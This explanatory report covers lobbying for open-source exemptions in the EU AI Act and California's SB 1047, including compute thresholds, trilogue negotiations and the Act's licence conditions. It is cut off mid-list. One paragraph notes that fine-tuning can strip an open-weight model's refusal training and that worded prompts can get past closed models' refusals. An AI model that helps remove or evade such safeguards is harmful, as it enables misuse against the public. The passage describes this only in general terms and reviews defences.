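# Open-source exemptions as a lobbying objective in EU and California frontier AI rules

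## Open-weight models and the two laws

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. The European Union wrote the AI Act, which covers the developers of such models, between 2021 and 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the largest models, in 2024. Companies, non-profit groups and investors with a stake in open release asked lawmakers in both places to treat open-weight models more lightly than closed ones, whose developers keep the weights on their own servers. They got part of what they wanted in the EU, where the AI Act exempts some openly released models from some duties. California's legislature adopted several amendments in their favor before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

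A rule is a carve-out if it expressly exempts openly released models from a duty, defines the duty's scope narrowly enough to exclude them, or gives them a lighter version of it.

### Weights, downloads and licences

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The developer sets them during training by running an enormous number of examples through the model and repeatedly adjusting the weights to bring the outputs closer to the ones it wants. The finished weights are stored as a set of files. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, too much for a laptop but a manageable download for a company or a university.

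Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the science by a large international group of experts. Copying the resulting files costs very little, so most commercial developers keep them to themselves. Their customers use the model through a chat application or an API, which lets other software send requests, while the model runs on the developer's own machines.

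Someone who has the weights can also change them. The most common way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data, at a small fraction of the original cost. A law firm might fine-tune a model for legal drafting, or a university for a language that the original developer neglected. Other methods, such as quantization, need no new data. Quantization stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine.

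Downloadable models normally come with a licence, and people disagree about which of these models to call open source. From here on, "open-source model" means an open-weight model under a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it. Many open-weight models don't meet this definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Meta's Llama models as an example, because Meta attached restrictive conditions and published no training code. Some people also refuse to call a model open source if its developer withholds the training data. The dispute has legal consequences because the AI Act's exemption depends on its own licence test. A licence is a weak way to control how people use a model. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, noted in its review of open-weight models that use restrictions can be hard to enforce.

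### What a developer gives up on release

Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall them. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but people who already have the files can pass them on. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send pieces of a file to one another, so no single party controls distribution. A developer also cannot fix every copy, as the operator of a closed model can. Users may welcome this permanence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The paper lists among the benefits of open weights that providers cannot change or withdraw a model on which others have built.

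The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see what people do with their copies. A hospital or a bank may prefer this because its data never leave its own computers. But it also means the developer cannot watch for a customer who is preparing a cyberattack and close the account, as the developer of a closed model can. NTIA notes, however, that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal demands to take a model down can work. Such demands are much harder to enforce against a small model on a private machine.

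Finally, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it, including its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but fine-tuning can undo that training, and anyone can then circulate the altered copy. Users can also get past a closed model's refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and some developers sell fine-tuning through an API, but the operator can still use filters and ban accounts. For open-weight models, the most promising defence is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this was ten times more effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

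These facts make some ordinary regulatory duties hard to meet. A developer can shut a model down only if it can reach the copies, and it can report misuse only if it can learn of it. Preventing harm from modified versions is harder still, because the developer may have no contact with the people who modify them. Backers of open release conclude that lawmakers must adapt such duties or drop them. The same facts can also support stricter law and more testing before release, because a mistake would be permanent. NTIA (2024) took a middle position that July, advising the federal government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them. It judged them by marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older tools such as search engines.

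### The AI Act

The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission describes it on its page *AI Act* as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Much of the Act regulates AI systems, or finished applications, according to the risk of their use. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The duties in that chapter fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models in the stricter systemic-risk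 tier must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models against attack and report serious incidents.

Those duties began on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission's AI Office gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models to test them, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement of the model rules went ahead on schedule, although the EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

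### SB 1047

SB 1047 was a state bill, but California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of covered models, those above set levels of computing power and cost, to have cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol before training began. They could not have used or released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from causes such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or comparably grave harm. The bill also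 applied to derivative models, meaning copies and modified versions, which worried open-weight developers most.

The Senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. Wiener narrowed it in June and again in August. Tech Policy Press gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30 to 9 in the Senate the next day. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The journalist Timothy B. Lee spent a week in July 2024 interviewing both camps for Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, and found that some critics were attacking provisions that Wiener had already removed. Lee still thought the critics were right on the main point, that the bill could discourage companies from releasing large open-weight models. A year after the veto, California enacted a lighter law on the same subject, SB 53.

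### Training compute and the two thresholds

Both laws identify the most powerful models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Compute is a rough measure of ability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. Llama 3.1 had 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Meta's own figure.

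The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can contest this presumption with evidence, and the Commission can designate other models on its own initiative. Commission guidelines from July 2025 set a much lower threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at all. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a model qualifies only if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The guidelines exclude specialised models, such as those for transcription, even if they meet both conditions.

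California set its threshold at more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times that of the EU's stricter tier, and added a second condition that the computing had to cost more than $100 million. The smallest data-centre cluster that SB 1047 would have regulated could perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, which no real cluster sustains for long, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^26 in just under twelve days.

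Llama 3.1 fell between the two laws' compute thresholds. It was by far the most powerful open-weight model up to that time, yet SB 1047 would not have covered it, while the AI Act placed it in the stricter tier. The California dispute was therefore about models that Meta and others had yet to build. Lee estimated that 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $100 million in mid-2024, so SB 1047's compute and cost conditions would at first have covered about the same models. As computing became cheaper, the cost condition would have exempted larger and larger models. State officials could have revised the compute threshold from 2027, but the $100 million threshold was fixed except for inflation.

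### Forms of carve-out

Lawmakers can favour open release in several ways, and a lobbying campaign may pursue more than one at a time.

- Full exemption: the law does not apply to openly released models at all.
- Exemption on conditions: some duties fall away if the model passes certain tests, for instance on its licence or its level of risk. The AI Act's model rules take this form.
- Narrower definition: the duty stays, but its terms leave released copies outside. SB 1047 defined a "full shutdown" so that it covered only models and derivatives that the developer controls.
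- Lighter duty: the developer has to do less, or meet a lower standard. In August 2024 the California bill moved from "reasonable assurance" against critical harm to "reasonable care".
- Defeat of the bill: nobody has the duty. Strictly this is no carve-out, but an open-weight developer ends up just as free of the duty as under a full exemption.

It is fairly easy to see who benefits from an express exemption for open models. A narrower definition or a lighter duty can help closed developers just as much, so it is harder to tell whose lobbying succeeded.

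### Who asked for them

Meta was the most prominent American company to release its leading models, called Llama, as downloadable weights. Hugging Face, founded in New York by French entrepreneurs, runs the best-known website for sharing models. Non-profit advocates, including Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, and the research group EleutherAI, defended open release as a public good. Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator invested in young companies, many of which build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own.

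Some developers of closed models also opposed SB 1047. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google and OpenAI, which kept their leading models closed, among the opponents alongside Meta. Anthropic, which also develops closed models, gave the bill cautious support, as did Elon Musk.

### Main dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
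| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |
| February 2024 | Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| May 2024 | The California Senate passes SB 1047 for the first time |
| 30 July 2024 | NTIA advises the US government to monitor open-weight models, not restrict them |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 28–29 August 2024 | Both houses in California pass the final SB 1047 |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
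| July 2025 | The Commission publishes guidelines on the model rules |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for model providers begin |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains enforcement powers over model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the EU market before August 2025 |

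## How the open-source exemption entered the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, each adopted their own version. All three had to agree on a final text, and in 2023 they negotiated their differences in closed meetings called trilogues. The Commission's text barely covered models, the Council's covered even open-source ones, and Parliament's exempted open-source components in general but not the contested general-purpose models. The exemption now in the Act took shape in the last two weeks of negotiations. By then, those it was supposed to benefit had asked for several different things.

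### Two drafts without an exemption

The Commission's 2021 proposal put most of its duties on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A research group that uploaded a model without turning it into a product had nothing to comply with, so the proposal contained no exemption for open models. In *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), EleutherAI and five other organisations praised the clarity of this approach, under which a model stayed outside the law until someone built it into a high-risk system.

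This approach left a gap. One model can be used in thousands of products, and a small company that builds a high-risk product on somebody else's model may be unable to find out how that model was trained. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the governments first considered putting some duties on general-purpose AI that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The Czech government, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2022, proposed applying all the high-risk duties to it.

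The Council adopted its position in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position applied to "general purpose AI systems", including pre-trained models that still needed fine-tuning, and its definition explicitly covered systems supplied as open-source software. The Council left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk requirements would apply to these systems. The text exempted scientific research and development, but a volunteer group that released a general-purpose model for anyone to use could have faced many of the same requirements as the maker of a medical device. The group would not have known which ones until the Commission decided.

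### Parliament's exemption and its last sentence

Open-source developers had more success in Parliament. GitHub, the code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, had lobbied on the Act since 2021. According to GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, the company recommended a tailored exemption to Parliament, its chief executive Thomas Dohmke argued in a Brussels speech for exempting developers, and in spring 2023 the company joined other groups in a letter asking for improvements.

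ChatGPT had meanwhile changed the debate in Parliament. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members (MEPs) leading work on the Act, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, counted 67 meetings on AI between MEPs and outside groups that month, the most in any month of 2023 (*Byte by byte*). Parliament then dropped the proposal and instead put separate duties on "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The committees agreed on the text on 11 May, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023), and the full Parliament adopted it in June.

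Three recitals in this text dealt with open source. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which help courts interpret the articles but cannot overrule them.

- Recital 12a exempted open-source components that nobody supplied commercially, with some exceptions for banned, high-risk and similar uses.
- Recital 12b explained that neither developing such components together nor putting them in an open repository counted as placing them on the market. Charging a price could count, and so could selling technical support or using the component to draw customers to a paid platform.
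- Recital 12c freed their developers from any duty to help companies that built products on them, and encouraged them to publish documentation such as model cards, which are short descriptions of a model's purpose, training and limits.

Article 2(5e) turned this into a binding exemption for "AI components" under free and open-source licences, but its last sentence read, "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models as defined in Art 3." The duties for foundation models in Article 28b also applied whether or not a model was under an open-source licence.

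It was therefore unclear whether the Act applied to a volunteer who uploaded a foundation model. Recital 12b suggested that the upload was not a market release and so triggered no duties, but the last sentence of Article 2(5e) suggested that the Act applied anyway. Parliament had also not defined "AI component", so it was unclear whether a model was one. *Joint IMCO LIBE report adopted in committee*, by Open Future, a European think tank that promotes shared digital resources, took the stricter reading, under which open-source general-purpose models would have to meet the same obligations as all others. That summer, Open Future and its partners estimated that several hundred openly available models already fitted the definition of a foundation model.

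### The joint paper of July 2023

The best-known open-source intervention was a joint paper published on 26 July 2023. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), published the same day, explained that Parliament's rules for foundation models had prompted it. The signatories were Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI, Open Future, Creative Commons, which maintains widely used copyright licences, and LAION, a non-profit that releases training datasets. Hugging Face's *Open ML Considerations in the EU AI Act* lists their five requests to lawmakers: define AI components, confirm that developing and uploading them triggers no duties, have the planned AI Office work with open-source developers, allow limited testing in real conditions before release, and scale the duties on foundation models to different kinds of development.

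The request about testing mattered for online demonstrations because Parliament's research exemption did not cover testing in real-world conditions. Developers often publish a demonstration with a model so that people without powerful computers can try it and look for faults. Hugging Face hosted about 50,000 of them.

The six organisations called a number of the duties on foundation models in Article 28b justified, and noted that any successful open-source project needs detailed documentation anyway because new contributors depend on it. They complained that the remaining duties were written as if every developer were a company with a product, a legal department and its own computers. EleutherAI had worked for almost three years as a volunteer group with no legal entity. BigScience, which built the multilingual model BLOOM, brought together more than 1,200 researchers and trained the model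 on a French public supercomputer.

EleutherAI and its partners singled out four of the proposed requirements. They objected most to the quality management system, which assumes a project has a final product to set standards for and staff who know the law. Volunteers also could not log energy use accurately, because only the owner of a computing cluster can measure it. It was unclear who in a loose collaboration would keep the documentation for ten years. If lawmakers meant "independent experts" to be paid auditors, hiring them would be expensive, even though outsiders could already inspect an open model for free.

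They proposed baseline duties for every foundation model that a developer put into service or made available on the market, and heavier duties only for models in commercial use or above a threshold that the AI Office would set and review. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, reviewed the same article in its proposed amendments, *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*, and judged that small developers could manage much less of it.

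| Duty in Parliament's Article 28b | Joint paper | Stability AI on small developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a): find and reduce risks, with independent experts | Baseline, with an objection to paid auditors | No specific objection |
| 2(b): check datasets for suitability and bias | Baseline | May lack the original data |
| 2(c): reach suitable levels of performance, safety and security | Higher level | Too few resources |
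| 2(d): reduce and log energy use | Higher level; volunteers cannot measure it | No specific objection |
| 2(e): write extensive technical documentation | Baseline | Too few resources |
| 2(f): run a quality management system | Higher level; the biggest obstacle | Too few resources |
| 2(g): register the model in an EU database | Higher level | Too few resources |
| 3: keep the documentation for ten years | Higher level; nobody to take responsibility | Too few resources |
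| 4: for generative models, disclose AI content, guard against illegal output and summarise copyrighted training data | Baseline | Too few resources for the summary |

Under this split, open and closed models of the same size would have had the same duties. But under the second of the five requests, uploading a model to a public repository would not count as making it available on the market. If the baseline applied only to models on the market or in service, a model that its developers merely uploaded could escape the baseline too. The six organisations wanted this rule to cover foundation models, since they criticised the sentence in Article 2(5e) that excluded them. They didn't explain how this exemption for non-commercial sharing fitted with their two levels.

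### How companies adapted the request

Microsoft sent governments its own recommendations on 11 September 2023. Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) cited the protection of open source in proposing to exempt foundation models from provisions 2(c), 2(d), 2(f), 2(g) and 3 unless their providers placed them on the market. GitHub and its partners had left the same five provisions out of their baseline. Microsoft also proposed rewording the last sentence of Article 2(5e) so that foundation models would lose the exemption only "to the extent they are placed on the market or put into service".

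In the same paper, Microsoft also asked to delete the references to independent experts, change "extensive" documentation to "appropriate" documentation and drop the public summary of copyrighted training data. These changes had little to do with volunteers and would have helped closed models just as much. By contrast, the open-source groups had listed the summary among the duties that should apply to every generative model.

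Stability AI wanted to change the draft Act's definitions. EU product rules generally begin to apply when a supplier makes a product available on the market, which the draft defined as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A free download could therefore count. Stability AI wanted to add that the free and open sharing of a component or model did not count "unless in the course of a commercial activity". Read literally, this repeats the existing condition, but it would have made sharing exempt until somebody showed that it was commercial.

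A second, more important amendment would limit Article 28b to models meant for high-risk systems. Developers of other models on the market would only have to make "best efforts" to follow a list of general principles, such as fairness and transparency. Makers of high-risk products would have to use a compliant model and get the necessary documents before release, so the work of checking would move from the model's developer to the company using it.

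Stability AI suggested judging a developer's intent by the developer's public statements, contracts with other companies and present or future financial interests. It contrasted an independent researcher who shares a fine-tuned model with a sophisticated firm that releases a powerful new one. Stability's own major releases would probably have counted as commercial under that test, but they could still have avoided Article 28b as long as Stability didn't intend them for high-risk uses.

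In June 2023 the employers' federation Polish Confederation Lewiatan asked, in *EU AI Act* (2023), for the open-source exemption to cover foundation models as well. Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act, Foundation Models* favoured a tiered approach in which a small company or research non-profit releasing an advanced open-source language model could apply for a waiver of certain duties. An authority would review each case before waiving any duty. By contrast, Bas (2023) argued in *AI Act Trilogue*, a paper for a Spanish-speaking organisation concerned with global catastrophes, that the most advanced models should comply whatever their licence.

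### The campaign against binding duties

Mistral, by contrast, campaigned against regulating foundation models in general, although it released open-weight models. Former Meta and Google researchers had founded the company in spring 2023. Its best-connected advocate was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a co-founding adviser to the company. He wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. In an October 2023 interview quoted by VentureBeat, he said the Act "could kill Mistral", depending on its final form.

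O also helped start an open letter signed by 150 European companies. The other initiators were René Obermann, chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, founding partner of the venture fund La Famiglia. They warned that Parliament's text would regulate foundation models heavily and impose disproportionate costs and liability on the companies that develop and use them. The passages that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes are about European competitiveness and productivity, and contain no request for special treatment of open models.

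At the start of October, the Commission suggested a compromise in the trilogues. All foundation models would have to follow basic good practice, such as documentation and testing, and some might face further duties, such as outside audits. Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023) noted how much this resembled the joint paper. Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, supported a tiered approach. According to Bareis's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), the talks broke down on 10 November because France, Germany and Italy would not accept it.

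The governments of Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper, which is the EU's term for an informal position paper. They argued that the Act should regulate the uses of AI because the risk lies there and not in the technology. They opposed a two-tier approach to foundation models. Under their proposal, developers would have to publish a model card with information such as the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and security tests, and codes of conduct would cover everything else. There would be no sanctions at first, but lawmakers could add them later if developers repeatedly broke the codes.

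The model card would technically have been mandatory, but for an initial period nobody could have punished a company for not publishing one. Bareis asked how a rule can be mandatory without enforcement. The German AI Association (2023) backed the governments and called a multi-tier scheme impractical and inflexible. The non-paper never mentions open source, and it mentions openness only as a quality of digital markets, alongside competition. Its proposal would have benefited a closed developer such as OpenAI as much as Mistral.

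This put the open-source groups on the opposite side from Europe's most prominent open-weight developer. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* rejected the three governments' plan and again recommended the joint paper's approach. In early December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, listed Open Future among the civil society groups that firmly supported requirements for such models.

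### Meta's 134-page table

Meta had the most obvious interest in an exemption for open models, but its requests are poorly documented. During the trilogues, officials worked from a table with one column each for the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's texts and a fourth for the draft agreement. Meta sent governments its own 134-page version, with "Meta's suggestion" in the fourth column and reasons for rewording dozens of provisions. Corporate Europe Observatory, which obtained lobbying papers from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests, reports that Meta objected to disclosing copyrighted training material and to reporting environmental effects.

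The investigation does not report whether the table included any proposal for open models. The document is therefore evidence of Meta's resources and of how closely its lobbyists followed the negotiation, but not evidence that Meta asked governments for the exemption.

Meta did promote open AI publicly at this time. It launched the AI Alliance with IBM in the same week as the final trilogue, two days before the compromise leaked, according to PYMNTS's *Europe's AI Legislation Exempts Open-Source Models*. But the governments had already seen the idea of exempting open models a week earlier.

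### The December compromise

The governments received a draft attached to a note from the Spanish chair dated 28 November 2023, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The draft used the term "general-purpose AI model" and had two tiers of duties. Every provider would have had the documentation, copyright and training-summary duties now in the Act, and would also have had to evaluate its model and make AI-generated output detectable. Providers of models with systemic risk would have had further duties. The draft presumed that a model had the capabilities for this tier if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP. A separate test was whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to the model.

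Governments were asked whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk and for open-source systems that were not high-risk, but the draft articles on models did not contain one. Ambassadors were due to discuss foundation models on 1 December. At that point, France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Spanish approach, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

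The final trilogue began on 6 December, and the proposed terms for open-source models leaked the next day. Reuters's *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo, 2023) reported that the Act would not apply to free and open-source licences except in cases such as high-risk or banned uses. The news site Euractiv published more detail, which Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reproduced. Open models whose developers published the parameters would be exempt from all obligations except the copyright policy, the training summary, the systemic-risk duties and certain responsibilities towards other companies in the supply chain. Negotiators reached a deal on the whole Act at the end of that week.

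Two other changes came with the exemption. The compute threshold for systemic risk fell from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, so the stricter tier, where the exemption did not apply, would cover much smaller models. The duty to evaluate a model moved from the list for all providers to the systemic-risk tier. Because the basic list was now short, an exemption from part of it removed fewer duties than it would have under Parliament's Article 28b. A developer of an ordinary open model would avoid some documentation, but even without the exemption it would not have had to run a quality management system.

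### Who won the exemption

Shortly after the deal, VentureBeat concluded that Mistral's lobbying seemed to have succeeded, because the Act gave broad exemptions to open-source models. The inference is natural, since Mistral had a former minister working for it, and he and Arthur Mensch, a Mistral co-founder, both sat on a new French government committee on AI. France took a position close to Mistral's and held up the negotiations. Bareis also writes that the three governments acted under pressure from Mistral and from Aleph Alpha, a German developer.

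Mistral and the three governments had opposed tiers and binding duties with sanctions, but the Act has both. They got an exemption that the governments had not requested in the non-paper. The exemption may have made the tiers easier for France to accept, and the Spanish chair may have had this in mind, but this isn't stated in any published document.

The wording of the note of 28 November suggests, if anything, that the exemption came from Parliament. The chair asked in a single question whether governments "could accept" the exemption and whether they had the flexibility to let future codes of practice cover the measurement of energy use. Parliament had demanded energy reporting. People usually ask a negotiating side for flexibility on things the other side wants, so the exemption was probably Parliament's too, as an extension of the one it had already adopted for components. In April 2025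 a group of MEPs that included Benifei credited Parliament with the exemption, in a letter published by the Open Source Initiative (2025), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The MEPs had a reason to stress Parliament's role, because they were protesting that companies such as Meta were calling restricted models open source, but Benifei had been present at the negotiations.

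The open-source groups' influence is easier to trace in the tiers than in the exemption. They published a two-level scheme in July, and the Commission proposed something similar in October. Even so, a direct link is hard to establish, because by the autumn several civil society groups favoured tiers and Parliament had already distinguished between kinds of general-purpose AI. The exemption does not match the groups' requests well, since they had accepted documentation as a baseline duty and the compromise removed it. Stability AI had said that small developers could not manage the summary of copyrighted training data, and Microsoft and Google had wanted that requirement removed, but the compromise kept a summary of training content even for open models. Of the requests above, the Polish employers' plain sentence is closest to the outcome, but there is no sign that anyone in the trilogue had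 it in mind.

Companies had far better access to policymakers than anyone else, judging by meeting counts. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies and trade associations accounted for 185 of the 277 meetings on AI that MEPs registered in 2023, and 84 of the 97 that senior Commission officials held. The MEP figures run only to mid-October. Neither count includes what people asked for, so we can't tell from them whether any of these meetings changed the wording on open source.

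### Open Future's objection to the result

On 14 December, less than a week after the deal, Open Future, one of the six signatories of the joint paper, criticized the exemption. In *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), Open Future's Paul Keller welcomed the tiers, which were very close to what the six had proposed. They required documentation and transparency for every model, and more for advanced models, whose developers can usually afford to comply. He argued that the tiers already gave open-source developers enough room, so the separate exemption that negotiators had added for open models was unnecessary.

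Keller argued that the exemption lets an open model be less well documented than a closed model of the same size, although openness is supposed to let outsiders see how something works. The tiers give ordinary models light duties, mostly documentation, and the exemption removes the documentation duties from open models only. In Keller's view, this gives a company that wants to avoid even basic transparency a reason to pick an open licence and ignore its spirit. Keller wanted the negotiators to use the remaining weeks of legal editing to confine the exemption to AI systems and regulate models through the tiers, but they kept it for models.

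One reply is that developers must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use to qualify for the exemption. Open Future itself praised these conditions as going well beyond what open-source licences normally require. Anyone can then test the model directly, which nobody outside the company can do with a closed one. "Extensive" documentation may also be a burden for a lone developer, as Stability AI had argued.

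The joint paper answers the first half of that reply well. EleutherAI and its partners had written that source code is usually enough to explain what ordinary software does. It isn't enough for an AI model, because the training data, the training method and the tests used along the way all shape the result, and none of them are apparent from the finished model. Developers of open models must still provide a summary of the training content, which covers part of this, but the exemption lets them leave out the record of how they trained and tested the model. The burden argument is stronger for volunteers than for companies, but below the systemic-risk threshold the exemption applies regardless of size, so a large company with a qualifying licence is excused from the same paperwork as a student.

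## What the AI Act exempts and which licences qualify

The AI Act exempts open models only if their licence qualifies, but it doesn't name any qualifying licences. It also doesn't define "open-source", as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes, which left the Commission some freedom to interpret the term. The Commission issued guidelines on this in July 2025. Meta's Llama licence doesn't qualify under them, but they are more lenient about business models than the Act's recitals.

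### Open-source systems

The Act's broadest-sounding exemption, Article 2(12), covers finished AI systems, not models. It exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as social scoring. Article 50 requires chatbots to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, and generators of text, images, audio or video to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Article 2(12) therefore does not exempt open-source chatbots.

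Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide for the Linux Foundation's European branch, concluded that the exemption covers only systems with minimal or no risk, such as spam filters, which carried no duties under the Act anyway. This is nearly right, but Article 4 requires everyone who provides AI systems or uses them professionally to promote AI literacy among their staff, and Article 2(12) seems to lift that duty for open-source systems. This benefit is small, and it shrank in July 2026, when lawmakers softened Article 4 so that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

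Article 25(4) is more useful to people who write software tools. A company that builds a high-risk system must sign a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical help it needs. Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't have to sign one, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. In 2023, Parliament had excluded foundation models in much the same way.

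### Open-source models

The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

- Keep a technical file on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act.
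- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of data mining.
- Publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, whom the authorities can deal with instead of the provider. Under Article 54, a representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

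Article 53(2) removes the first two duties for qualifying open-source models, and Article 54(6) removes the representative.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file, Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for downstream firms, Article 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
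| Summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the authorities, Article 53(3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers outside the EU, Article 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and security, Article 55 | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

An open-weight model whose licence fails the test has the same duties as a closed one.

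Recital 102 justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and the economy, and that a developer who publishes the weights, with information on the model's architecture and use, is already very transparent. Two of the duties still apply because, according to Recital 104, publishing the weights reveals little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright. The same recital denies the exemption to models with systemic risk because openness alone is not a sufficient reason to excuse them. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

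The transparency argument justifies waiving the documentation for downstream firms better than it justifies waiving the technical file. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's capabilities and limitations and explain how to build it into a product. That is much of what Article 53(1)(b) would have required, so downstream firms lose fairly little. But nothing replaces the technical file, which records how the model was trained and tested. Paul Keller of Open Future had complained about this gap in December 2023. The file also covers energy consumption, so ordinary open-source models are exempt from the energy reporting that Parliament had demanded.

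The exemption matters mainly to developers with a budget, because volunteers and students may not need it. Under the Act, only commercial supply, paid or free, puts a model on the market. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that this definition, which Stability AI wanted to change in 2023, is still in force. Someone with no commercial activity can therefore argue that the model rules don't apply. The compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models also protects small projects. The Commission had proposed a lower figure but raised it after noticing that its examples of smaller models came from academic groups and research non-profits. It did not consider those models typical of the ones the Act should cover.

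### The four rights

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 a provider who wrongly relies on the exemption has risked a fine. A licence must grant all four of these rights:

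- Access: anyone can obtain the model without paying. The developer may check who its users are for safety or security reasons, but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.
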